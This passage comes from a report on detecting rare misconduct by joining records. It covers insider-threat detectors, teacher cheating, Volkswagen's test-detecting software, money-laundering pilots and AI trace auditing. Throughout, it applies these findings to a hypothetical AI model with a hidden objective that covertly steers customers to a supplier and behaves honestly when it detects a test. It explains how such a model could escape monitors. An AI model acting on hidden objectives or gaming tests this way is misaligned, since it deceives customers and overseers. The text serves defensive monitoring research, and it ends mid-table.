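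Gill and colleagues then dropped the assumption that all nurses have the same rate of incidents. Nurses care for different patients, work different shifts and differ in how readily they call a doctor, which is how an event comes to be recorded as an incident. If the rates follow an exponential distribution, the probability that a nurse has k or more incidents is (m / (1 + m))^k, where m is the number expected at the average rate. For m = 3.13 and k = 14, this is about 0.021, or 1 in 49. The result depends on how much nurses vary, which Gill and colleagues assumed instead of measuring. In their model, there is a two-thirds chance that one of two randomly chosen nurses has at least twice the other's rate. Even so, the result shows that the original figure relied heavily on assuming that all nurses have the same rate.

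The search for a suspect also shaped the data. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, and much of the evidence came from the memories of staff who knew whom the police suspected. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious because she had been there. The apparent link between her presence and suspicious incidents therefore came partly from how people selected, recalled and classified those incidents.

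The court's expert tried to correct for the search by multiplying the p-value for the first ward by 27, the number of nurses who worked there. But the expert also assumed that the ward had seen an unusual surge of incidents, when it had recorded more two years earlier under a different ward name. The hospital's director had not given investigators those earlier figures. The rise in deaths also had possible confounders. Green and colleagues explain that it coincided with de Berk's promotion to harder tasks and with a decision to move babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her type of ward.

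The appeal judges wrote that probability calculations had played no part in their verdict, but Gill and colleagues argue that the judgment still relied on an intuition that so many incidents were very improbable. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and a court acquitted de Berk in April 2010.

Green and colleagues wrote their 2022 guidance for the Royal Statistical Society with such cases in mind. They recommend that investigators consult independent experts about every plausible cause, including changes in patients, staffing and policy. For instance, a rise in deaths in an English neonatal ward raised suspicions of misconduct until a statistician worked out when the rise began and a specialist recognised that date as the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula.

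They also recommend looking for other kinds of evidence, because murder by medical staff is so rare that even a million-to-one coincidence may be the more likely explanation. The English doctor Harold Shipman had an unusually high death rate among his patients, but the case against him also included altered wills and falsified medical records. If a careful investigation finds no such evidence where it would be expected, its absence can be strong evidence of innocence.

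Their main protection against bias is blinding. For example, a toxicologist testing samples for poison shouldn't know which patients the suspect could have reached. The cloud assistant's firm could blind the people who review flagged sessions by replacing the suppliers' names with letters, mixing in ordinary sessions, and withholding the token counts until the reviewers have recorded whether each recommendation was justified.

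## What has insider-threat detection shown?

Companies have long searched their own records for trusted people working against them, much as the cloud assistant's firm would have to search for a covert assistant. An engineer who plans to leave with a company's designs might open project files, copy some to a removable drive and message two colleagues about a new business. The combination looks suspicious, but Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) note in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* that each activity may be authorised and legitimate in another context.

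Such an insider also does a lot of real work, because an employee who stopped working would soon attract attention. The covert assistant's work is likewise permitted and mostly honest. Researchers have tested insider-threat detectors on the records of large companies, which provides some evidence of how well the detectors work amid the ordinary activity of thousands of people.

### Why most alarms are false

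A detector's precision, the share of flagged cases that are guilty, follows from three numbers:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

Here b is the base rate, f is the false positive rate, and s is the sensitivity, also called power. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 1 case in 1,000 is guilty, a million cases produce 500 true alarms and 999 false ones, so the precision is about 33%. If only 1 case in a million is guilty, precision falls to 0.05%, or one guilty case in every 2,000 flagged.

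This table gives the precision for other combinations, always with a sensitivity of 50%.

| Base rate | False positive rate 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

When guilty cases are 10 times rarer, the false positive rate has to be about 10 times lower to keep the same precision. Better sensitivity helps much less, because even a detector that caught every guilty case could at most double these figures.

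*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer break-ins. It uses the example of a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector flags all 20 and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% are. Missing some of the intrusion entries matters much less. A detector that misses 30% of them at the lower false positive rate still has 58% real alarms. The published anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates at least 10 times too high for this network. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

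The base rate depends on what the detector counts as a case. One thief among 5,500 employees is about 0.02% of the staff, while the thief's few hundred suspicious actions are less than 0.001% of the 100 million or more actions in a month. Detectors that score people or days therefore have a higher base rate than detectors that score single actions.

### PRODIGAL: a search through 5,500 employees' records

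PRODIGAL was a prototype that the company SAIC and four universities built for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its data came from monitoring software on the computers of about 5,500 employees at an unnamed company. The software recorded about 5.5 million actions a day, including logins, emails, instant messages, printing, web browsing, and file and program use. Senator and colleagues turned these into more than 100 features, mostly counts and ratios for each person over a day or a month, such as the share of a person's file activity that involved removable drives.

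A separate team of specialists, led by CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote scenarios based on known cases and added invented actions to the records of real employees whose usual work suited each scenario. The planted activity affected about 0.2% of employees and 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day). PRODIGAL's developers learned which activity was planted only after they had produced their rankings. They treated all the real activity as innocent, so flagging a real thief would have counted as a false alarm.

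In the main scenario, three employees conspired by message and email to steal designs and start a competing company. The best result for user-days was an area under the curve of 0.979, which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted user-day ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. This means that, on average, 2.1% of ordinary user-days rank above a planted one, or more than 3,000 in a month with 150,000 user-days.

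Senator and colleagues also reported a lift of 65 for the top 50 user-days, so planted activity was 65 times as common there as in the data overall. Since the overall rate was 0.08%, the precision was about 65 × 0.08% = 5.2%, or two to three planted user-days among the 50. Their results for September, which had 98 planted user-days, show how much the measure of success matters.

| What the detector looked for | Area under the curve | Planted in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
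|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days unusual for that employee | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Days unusual compared with all staff that day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| A leader recruiting others to steal designs | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The third detector had the lowest area under the curve but by far the best results near the top of the list, where an investigator would start. It combined file activity with the network of people who messaged one another, and searched the messages for suspicious phrases. Its designers didn't know what the other team had planted, but they had imagined a similar plot. The detector ignored all 33 planted user-days that didn't fit its assumptions. The cloud assistant's firm could probably make a similar trade-off by building a detector for one suspected objective, such as favouring a supplier. That detector might have much better precision than a general search but miss other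 objectives entirely.

PRODIGAL also provides some evidence that weak signs are useful in combination. When the researchers removed the 29 of 83 features that varied least between user-days, the area under the curve fell from 0.970 to 0.793. They concluded that an analyst who concentrated on a few strong features would miss important combinations. However, some of the removed features may have been useful by themselves. A feature that is almost always zero, such as the use of a rare kind of drive, varies little but could be a clear sign of theft. The experiment also removed individual features instead of whole kinds of record, so it doesn't measure what joining another stream would add.

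How useful each data stream was depended on the planted crime. A detector based on web browsing did badly because the planted thieves did little on the web. In an AI test that planted only one kind of covert behaviour, each stream's usefulness would likewise depend on that behaviour.

### Combining detectors when nobody knows which is best

A company can't tell in advance which of its detectors will work best on the next crime. Young, Memory and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, tested PRODIGAL on eight months of data with 13 planted scenarios. Five methods each had the best result in at least one month. The researchers combined detectors into an ensemble without using information about which activity was planted. They first found the user-days that the detectors generally ranked highest, then averaged the scores of detectors that agreed with this consensus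 but overlapped little with each other.

Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* that over 16 months the ensemble came within 5% of the best single detectors, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. But in Young and colleagues' monthly figures, the ensemble's area under the curve was only 91% of the best detector's in each of the first two months, and 97% to 100% in the other six.

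A gap of a few percent in score can also mean many more false alarms. In September 2012, the ensemble scored 0.882 and the best detector 0.970. The ensemble therefore ranked 12% of ordinary user-days above a planted one, four times the best detector's 3%. The ensemble protected the company against choosing a bad detector, but on this measure it never clearly beat the best one. Many of the detectors already used several kinds of record, so the comparison tested combining methods rather than adding streams.

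PRODIGAL was still useful despite its low precision. The October data included two groups of three conspirators, whose planted actions made up about 0.5% of their activity that month. Each group was detectable because its file use surged, with the increase spread roughly equally among the three people over five days. Out of about 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked one from the first group and one from the second 13th and 17th, in some order. An analyst working down the list would have reached both groups within 17 cases, and could then have looked at the people the flagged users were messaging.

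### How Google's Facade compares people with their actions

Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to look for employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have taken over employees' accounts (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). The system covers records of access to documents and database tables, and of requests to internal websites and services.

For each event, Facade compares a context with an action. The context describes the employee, mainly through the people they work with, such as those who meet with them, review their code or share their manager. The action describes the document or other resource, mainly through the people who have used it before. Two neural networks turn the context and the action into lists of numbers, and the distance between the lists is the anomaly score. An employee who opens a file that close colleagues often use gets a low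 score.

Google doesn't have enough known attacks to train the networks on, so the researchers trained them on a year of ordinary events and on artificial pairs that combine one person's context with another person's action. Like the shuffled records in the previous section, these pairs have lost any real connection between their two parts. PRODIGAL's most successful family of detectors similarly learned to tell real user-days from artificial ones in which each feature was drawn separately.

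Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this training ranks events by their lift:

lift = P(action given context) / P(action).

Lift is an action's rate within a role divided by its rate across the company, and the lowest lift is the most suspicious. Suppose 1 in 10,000 document views at a company is of a chip design. If the rate is 1 in 10 among chip designers, their lift is 1,000. If it is 1 in 10 million among recruiters, their lift is 0.001. An action that is rare across the company isn't suspicious if it is common in the person's role.

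Two further steps reduce false alarms. Facade first discards a high-scoring event if several other people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. It then groups each person's actions from the past seven days by similarity and adds together the highest score from each group. For example, three similar requests with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, plus an unrelated document view with a score of 0.7, give a total of 1.6, whereas adding all four scores would give 3.3. Grouping stops a web page that triggers hundreds of automatic requests from making an employee look suspicious, and it gives the highest totals to people who do several different unusual things.

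### What Facade found

Fifteen Google employees spent two weeks acting as attackers. They chose their own methods and looked for secrets about an upcoming device, AI research, a media platform or undisclosed security flaws. Investigators matched 980 events to the attacks. Google records about 10 billion events a year, even after Facade merges repeated ones.

The most suspicious attack event ranked within the top 0.0003% of all events. This is an extremely low false positive rate, but at 10 billion events a year it amounts to 30,000 events, or about 82 a day. If analysts checked the top 1 in 100,000 events, they would review about 3,800 events over two weeks and find four attack events, all aimed at the device, for a precision of about 0.1%. Kantchelian and colleagues concluded that constantly checking single events was too expensive.

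Ranking people worked much better. With a budget of 10 audits a day, Facade found three or four of the 15 attackers. The researchers report a false positive rate of less than 0.01% for attackers, based on auditing 10 people a day in a workforce of more than 100,000. That is a daily rate, and it adds up to 3,650 audits a year. Analysts would have made about 140 audits during the two-week exercise, and roughly 2% to 3% of those would have caught an attacker, assuming the analysts recognised every attacker they audited.

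Most of this success depended on how Facade added up the events. Simpler methods, such as taking each person's highest, average or total score, needed budgets orders of magnitude larger for similar results. Discarding shared anomalies reduced the number of checks needed to find an attack by a factor of more than 20 for web and service requests and by nearly half for database tables, but made no noticeable difference for documents. The evaluation doesn't give the number of attackers found using only one kind of record, so the benefit of joining all three kinds is unclear.

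In its first weeks of real use, Facade found several serious malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected, including early preparations for an attack. Kantchelian and colleagues don't give the number of alarms or missed cases in normal use. The peer-reviewed version of *Facade*, published in 2026, contains the same test with 15 attackers. Google has kept using the system for years, which is encouraging, but the only measured detection rate comes from simulated attacks.

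### Contaminated records

Facade's training relies on nearly all past activity being innocent. To test this, the researchers copied the simulated attacks into the training data and labelled them as normal. With up to four copies of each, analysts could still detect attacks by checking 1 event in 100,000. With 256 copies or more, Facade did worse than random guessing. At 256 copies, the attacks made up about 250,000 of the 10 billion training events, or 0.0025%.

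Covert sessions would be 0.1% of the cloud assistant's records, or 40 times as much. This suggests that a detector trained on the assistant's own history could learn to treat the steering as normal, although the comparison is rough because exact copies are probably easier to learn than varied examples of steering.

Errors in joining records can also harm this kind of detector. Facade still found some attacks when less than 1% of its supposedly normal training pairs were actually mismatched, but its performance worsened as the share rose. Wrong links in the live data could do more harm. They usually weaken correlations, as an earlier section explained, and a detector of unusual combinations would also mistake many of them for anomalies. If 1% of a million sessions had the wrong reading records attached, 10,000 sessions would be mismatched, compared with 1,000 covert ones.

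### Results that depend on synthetic employees

Companies rarely publish records of their staff, so many researchers use the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, also from Carnegie Mellon. A computer program generated all of its employees and their activity. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that its innocent activity is too predictable, because the program draws it at random from simple assumptions, while real employees' behavior varies much more. Detectors tested on the dataset could therefore produce many more false alarms in a real company. Even on the synthetic data, published false positive rates are often around 1%.

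Some of the clearest gains from combining different kinds of records come from this dataset. *ADSAGE* (Garchery and Granitzer, 2020) compared detectors that each used only one kind of record (logins, emails or web browsing) with an earlier system that used all the available records. The score was the average share of malicious users found per day, across investigation budgets of up to 400 people a day.

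| Records used | Best score |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | 0.199 |
| Logins | 0.432 |
| Emails | 0.447 |
| All available records | 0.731 |

The gain is large, but the earlier system also used a different method, so the extra records may not account for all of it. A daily budget of 400 is 10% of the dataset's 4,000 employees. Facade's budget was about a thousandth of that share.

Combining records could help because different records were useful for detecting different crimes. Login records helped find a system administrator who stole a supervisor's password, but not an employee who looked for a new job and took data along, because that scenario involved no suspicious logins. Emails and web browsing were much better for the second case. The cloud assistant's records might complement each other similarly, with some kinds of steering showing up in the activity logs and others in the bills.

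Garchery and Granitzer also tried their method on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had carried out attacks. It did no better than a simple rule that flagged any login from a computer the person had not used before. They couldn't use this data to test whether combining records helps, because the laboratory had labelled the attacks only in the login records.

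Some tests on the synthetic data also change the base rate. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to read the logs and limited the innocent examples to fewer than 20,000. It reported precisions of 93.3% and 97.5% on two versions of the dataset, with false positive rates of 2.2% and 1.9%. These figures imply, by the formula above, that about 24% and 43% of the examples were malicious. If 1 in 1,000 were malicious instead, the same detectors would have only 4% to 5% precision. The researchers also estimate that their system could cut log reviews by security staff at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, by about 90%, but they don't estimate how many real threats it would miss there.

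### Copies of one model are poor peers

Facade describes a person by their meetings, code reviews and managers, so it can't simply treat an AI agent as another employee. Kantchelian and colleagues write that finding suitable measurements for AI agents is an open question. The cloud assistant's firm could try using the customer's request as the context and the documents the assistant reads as the action, and create artificial pairs by matching one customer's request with the documents from another session.

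The greater difficulty is deciding whose behaviour counts as normal. Facade can discard anomalies that similar people share because an attacker would find it much harder to compromise several employees than one. This assumption fails for an AI model because every session of the cloud assistant runs on the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every session would have the same hidden objective. If the assistant steers 40 similar customers to its supplier in one week, each session will look normal compared with the other 39, and the filter may discard them all.

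Lift has a related weakness. If a detector learned from the same model it is checking, then the more often the model acts on its objective, the more normal that behavior looks. Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's documents in 5% of all sessions, but only a covert assistant would read them for a certain kind of request. If it reads them for 1 in 1,000 of these requests, the lift is 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02, which is suspiciously low. If it reads them for 1 in 20, the lift is 1, which looks normal.

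Facade's way of combining events would also hide repetition. If the covert sessions all look alike, Facade would group them and count only the highest score. This makes sense for people, because their repeated actions often come from one web page or task. For a model with a hidden objective, repetition is an important part of the evidence, so the firm should add up the sessions instead, as in the calculations in earlier sections.

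Comparing copies still helps when something has affected only some of them, such as a sentence planted in one customer's saved memories. If the firm suspects that an update introduced the objective, it could also compare the assistant with its own past behavior, as PRODIGAL's detectors did with employees. Otherwise it needs a comparison from outside the model. Other models might serve as substitute peers, as a later section discusses.

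### A few suspects instead of thousands

Google has more than 100,000 employees to check, but the cloud assistant's firm might release only five versions of its model in a year. If it tests each version once with a false positive rate of 0.001, it can expect one false alarm every 200 years. Investigators would have plenty of time to examine every alarm. They would also have evidence from hundreds of thousands of sessions with each version, whereas PRODIGAL had only about a month of activity for each employee.

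The precision still depends on how likely a version is to have a hidden objective. If the test has 80% power, an alarm is right 89% of the time when that probability is 1 in 100, and 44% of the time when it is 1 in 1,000. CERT's specialists could base their scenarios on known insider crimes, but nobody has a comparable record of hidden objectives in deployed models to estimate the probability from.

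The false positive rate is also uncertain, because it is now the share of honest models that would fail the test. More sessions make the measurement of each model more precise, but honest models may differ from one another for innocent reasons, such as the preferences for particular websites that Song and colleagues found. The firm needs many honest models to learn how often one would look as biased as the suspect. Suppose it has 20 earlier versions that it somehow knows to be honest, and none of them fails. If the false positive rate were actually 10%, there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 would pass, assuming that the versions are independent. With a rate of 10% instead of 0.1%, the precision in the first example would fall from 89% to about 7%. Consecutive versions often share training data and methods, so 20 versions probably provide less evidence than 20 unrelated models would.

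## What has fraud detection shown?

Most measured results on insider threats come from planted attacks. Fraud researchers have also studied real offenders, and investigators could sometimes check an accusation by taking a new measurement.

### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Starting in 1996, Chicago's public schools used test scores to put weak schools on probation and to decide which pupils moved up a grade. This gave teachers a stronger reason to cheat, for example by correcting answer sheets before handing them in. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt combined two signals to search for such cheating in multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000.

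The first was an unusual swing in scores. If a teacher changes answers, the class's scores jump that year, but the pupils have learned nothing extra and fall back the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain among all classes in the same grade, subject and year, from 0 to 1, and calculated

score swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, because pupils keep much of what they have learned. It would score only 1.06.

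The second signal was a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt predicted each pupil's answers from past scores and background, and looked for unlikely blocks of identical answers and unusually close agreement across the class. They also checked whether this agreement was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right. For example, it is normal for ten bright pupils to answer the first five questions correctly, but it looks suspicious if every pupil in a weak class gives the same correct answers to the last five, which are usually the hardest.

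Neither signal was enough by itself to identify cheating, because scores vary a lot from year to year and pupils may answer alike because their teacher spent months on one topic. But in classes that probably hadn't cheated, the two signals were only weakly related. If they were unrelated, 0.25% of classes (5% × 5%) would be in the top 5% on both, but more than 1% were.

Jacob and Levitt measured how suspicious answers and extreme score swings were related in honest classes, rather than assuming they were unrelated. They used classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles for suspicious answers, where they expected few cheaters. They projected this relationship to the top of the ranking and counted how many more classes had extreme score swings than it predicted. They estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on any given test, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the year's four tests,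 depending on the cutoffs.

The cloud assistant's firm could use the same method to allow for the innocent correlation between favourable mentions and reading tokens. However, the method assumes the correlation is the same in extreme sessions as in ordinary ones. Sessions in which customers ask about the supplier by name would probably be concentrated at the extreme end, and the firm could mistake them for covert sessions.

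The method also missed a lot of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt changed three consecutive answers on real answer sheets for a quarter of a class, it caught only 4% of cases. With six answers changed for half the class, it caught just under 60%, or 34% if the changes were scattered to look less suspicious. It rarely flagged good teachers, though. When they simulated a teacher who had honestly raised half the class's scores by six questions, the method flagged the class 2% of the time.

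### Retesting the suspects

In spring 2002, the school district let the economists Jacob and Levitt choose classes for a retest. The following year's scores didn't exist yet, so the economists used large gains in the current year as the first signal. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version and guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classes.

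| Why the class was chosen | Classes | Change in reading score | Change in maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Large gains only | 17 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | −6.8 | no retest |
| Random choice | 24 | −2.3 (subjects combined) | |

A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year, so the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in reading. The classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept nearly all of those gains. The comparison matters because any group chosen for unusually high scores tends to score somewhat lower on a second test, even if nobody cheated.

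The results support combining the signals, but they also suggest that the answer patterns provided most of the useful information. In maths, scores in classes with suspicious answers fell by about the same amount on the retest whether or not the classes had made large gains. Large gains alone were a poor guide to cheating, although the district had recently used them to choose classes for retests. Adding the answer patterns therefore mainly protected good teachers from suspicion.

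Jacob and Levitt had given all four answer patterns equal weight, but the retests also showed that some were much more informative than others. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was by far the best predictor of a falling score, while identical blocks of answers were a weak predictor, though they look convincing. Evidence from other subjects added little. Extreme values on every measure in all three of a class's other tests predicted an extra fall of only about 5 points.

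The district investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls, examining erasures and visiting schools. It later started disciplinary action against several teachers, principals and other staff. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to discipline.

This check worked because the pupils took the retest and the suspected teachers had no chance to interfere. An AI model would be harder to retest because it would be both the suspect and the test-taker, and it might detect the test and behave well.

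### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved this way. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and measured their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about 10 times the limit.

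In the laboratory of California's air regulator, the two high-emitting cars produced 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre on the official test, well below the limit of about 0.043. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the second car averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, about 16 times its laboratory result.

The researchers could rule out some innocent explanations because they had checked the cars for fault codes and started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. Still, testing on a single route could have been misleading. The third car had high emissions in the hills, and the second was within the limit when cruising at a steady speed on flat roads. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

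The discrepancy alone was not enough to identify its cause. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation in September 2015, 16 months after the researchers' report. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the notice as listing steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the clues the software used. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million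 cars.

Regulators and drivers had to find an aim that nobody had told them about, though it wasn't a hidden objective in the strict sense, because the company that installed the software had designed it for this purpose. More laboratory tests would only have made them more confident that the cars were clean. The useful step was to measure the same thing in a second setting. If the cloud assistant gave honest advice whenever it detected a test, the firm would likewise have to compare test results with live sessions on similar requests.

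The gap between road and laboratory emissions was also enormous, so the case offers little evidence about finding faint signals. Two cars were enough to expose the problem because the excess pollution appeared in most ordinary driving, whereas the covert assistant steers only 1 customer in 1,000.

### Joining banks' records

Money laundering is closer to the faint-signal problem. A launderer can pass money through several banks so that each one sees only a few ordinary payments. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has run two experiments to test whether joining financial records would expose such schemes.

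The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses across 29 financial institutions in six countries. It planted laundering schemes in the simulation and compared detectors given one institution's payments, one country's payments, or all of them. Fixed rules that each institution applied to its own data found at most 25% of the launderers. A graph neural network, which learns from patterns of connections between accounts, found about 80% when given payments from all six countries.

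Only part of this threefold gain comes from joining the data. Even when each institution worked separately, machine-learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. Joining the data then raised the share of launderers found from a little over half to about 80%. It had a larger effect on false alarms. For every 100 false alarms from rules applied separately, the graph network would produce about 60 on separate data, about 25 with a national view and about 20 with the best cross-border arrangement. Joining therefore removed about two-thirds of the false alarms that remained after the switch to a better model.

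The gain also depended on using the connections. Two other methods, a simple statistical model and an anomaly detector, improved relatively little with more data. Similarly, if the cloud assistant's firm combined all its customers' sessions in one table but still scored each session separately, it could miss a pattern that spans customers.

The project tried several ways to protect privacy. When institutions encrypted account details, added random noise to the payment data and pooled the results across borders, detection was about 75%. When they kept their payment data private and shared only what their models had learned, detection was slightly below 70%, but false alarms fell by only 40% compared with separate rules, no more than machine learning achieved without any sharing. Each institution had a better detector but still couldn't see the rest of the network. Firms whose customers keep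 their own AI records could face the same limit.

### Joining two views of the same accounts

Aurora joined one kind of record from many places. *Project Hertha* (2025), by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, is closer to joining different telemetry streams. Banks know a lot about their own customers, including cash deposits and card payments, but can't follow money after it leaves. The operator of a payment system sees transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers. The researchers calculated a risk score for each account from the operator's data and added the score as an input to the banks' own models.

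One study simulated a year of activity with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, including 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. The models trained on seven types, and the other three served as new schemes. Each detector flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
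| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Joining the operator's data with the banks' data found about 12% more illicit accounts overall and about 26% more in the new schemes. About 1% of the accounts were illicit, so roughly as many accounts were flagged as were illicit. About 56% of the banks' alarms were therefore false without the operator's data and about 51% with it, a reduction of roughly a tenth. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall gain "material, but small".

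Joining data doubled the accuracy of detection for some schemes that used many accounts at different banks, but it was much less useful for schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. The results also depended on how the scores were combined. Relying entirely on the payment system's score was worse than using the banks' own models. Taking the higher of the two scores helped somewhat, but the best method used confirmed past cases to learn when the payment system's score was informative.

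### What simulated launderers can show

Both projects used synthetic data because no complete record of real laundering exists. As in the insider-threat tests, the results therefore depend on the researchers' assumptions about how the crime is committed.

The design of Aurora's test probably favoured joining data. Its researchers planted schemes that moved money through layers of accounts at different institutions, techniques they call "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project". They assumed that every institution used the same data format, no fields were missing, each scheme lasted at most 14 days and criminals didn't change their methods. In such data, errors in linking records can't hide a scheme or create a false one. The BIS Innovation Hub recommends large pilots with real data, running alongside existing systems.

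Hertha's researchers adjusted their simulated customers to match real payment statistics. They had no such check for the laundering schemes, which came from published reports and expert advice. The data also had no business accounts, whose large and irregular payments might cause many false alarms. The results are therefore stronger evidence that joining data can help against some scheme designs than that it would help by 12% in practice.

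### When few cases are known

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made an influential argument against searching large databases for rare offenders. They define data mining as a search for previously unknown patterns that can predict future outcomes, and argue that it suits detecting credit-card fraud but not finding terrorists.

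Card companies see many frauds, and customers report which payments were fraudulent. A model can learn from these labelled cases, and the company soon finds out whether the model's predictions were right. Terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so there are too few examples to find a reliable pattern.

The consequences of errors also differ greatly between fraud detection and counterterrorism. Checking an alarm is worthwhile if the probability that it is right, multiplied by the loss the check could prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a card company spends $1 to ask a customer about a payment, and stopping a fraud saves $200. Checks then pay for themselves even if only 1 alarm in 200 is right. A false suspicion of terrorism can deprive an innocent person of privacy or liberty, and it takes investigators away from better leads. Jonas and Harper note that the US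 government already had information about key members of the September 11 plot, who had many connections to one another. Investigators could have followed those connections without a general model of how terrorists behave.

Unsupervised methods look for anomalies without labelled examples, so they could be used where there are no past cases, but Hertha gives little support for relying on them. Using the payment system's data, its unsupervised detector found only 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for a supervised model trained on labelled cases. Most unusual accounts were innocent, so between 92% and 95% of the unsupervised detector's alarms were false. This was still about six times better than choosing accounts at random.

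Labelled cases helped even with types of scheme that were not in the training data. The supervised model found 31% of the accounts in these schemes, while the unsupervised detector found 5%. This suggests that learning from one kind of offender can help to catch another, but the new schemes partly resembled the known ones. One of them moved money through the same shape of network as a scheme in the training data, and shared other warning signs with the known schemes, such as new accounts and dealings with risky countries.

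Network methods instead examine connections, because a group of offenders may leave a pattern in them even if each member looks normal. Aurora's graph network detected such patterns very well, but it was also trained on labelled launderers. Its success supports using connections, but doesn't show that a detector can work without known cases.

The teacher-cheating studies are a better counterexample because Jacob and Levitt didn't train their method on confirmed cheaters. Google's Facade also learned without known attacks. Lacking labelled cases is therefore less of an obstacle when investigators have a specific idea of what the offence would change and can check individual suspects.

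Hidden objectives share features with both of Jonas and Harper's examples. As with terrorism, there is no large collection of confirmed cases from deployed models, and different models might have very different aims. A detector trained on a model that favours a cloud supplier might not detect one that weakens the security of the code it writes.

Within a single model, though, the problem looks more like card fraud. The cloud assistant's 1,000 covert sessions all serve the same aim, so if the firm confirmed a few, it could use them as labelled cases to search for the rest. Checking a session is also fairly cheap. The single-stream alarm from the first section flags about 46 sessions for each covert one, so if a review costs $50, finding a covert session costs about $2,300, which could easily be worthwhile for large cloud contracts. But the firm would need much stronger evidence to conclude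 that the model has a hidden objective than to review a session, because a wrong conclusion might lead it to withdraw a good product.

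## What has been shown on AI systems so far?

Researchers have started to search AI agents' records for misbehaviour that is hard to see in a single session. Most use only traces, the records of what an agent said and did, so their results are mainly evidence about joining many sessions. There is much less evidence about joining different streams.

### Traces that are harmful only in combination

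A person who wants ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, could ask an AI model for a script that encrypts files in one conversation and a page that demands payment in another. Neither request proves much by itself. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) presents Meerkat, a system that searches for sets of traces like these.

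The auditor gives Meerkat a collection of traces and a rule in ordinary language, for example that a model's answers must not combine to cause harm. Meerkat converts each trace into a list of numbers representing its content, and uses these lists to group similar traces into clusters and sub-clusters. An AI agent investigates the clusters, and can skim those that look harmless and compare the traces within suspicious ones. It scores each trace for how likely it is to belong to a set that breaks the rule, and gives a verdict on the whole collection.

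Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on collections with known offenders.

| Source of the traces | What the guilty traces contain | Traces per collection |
|---|---|---|
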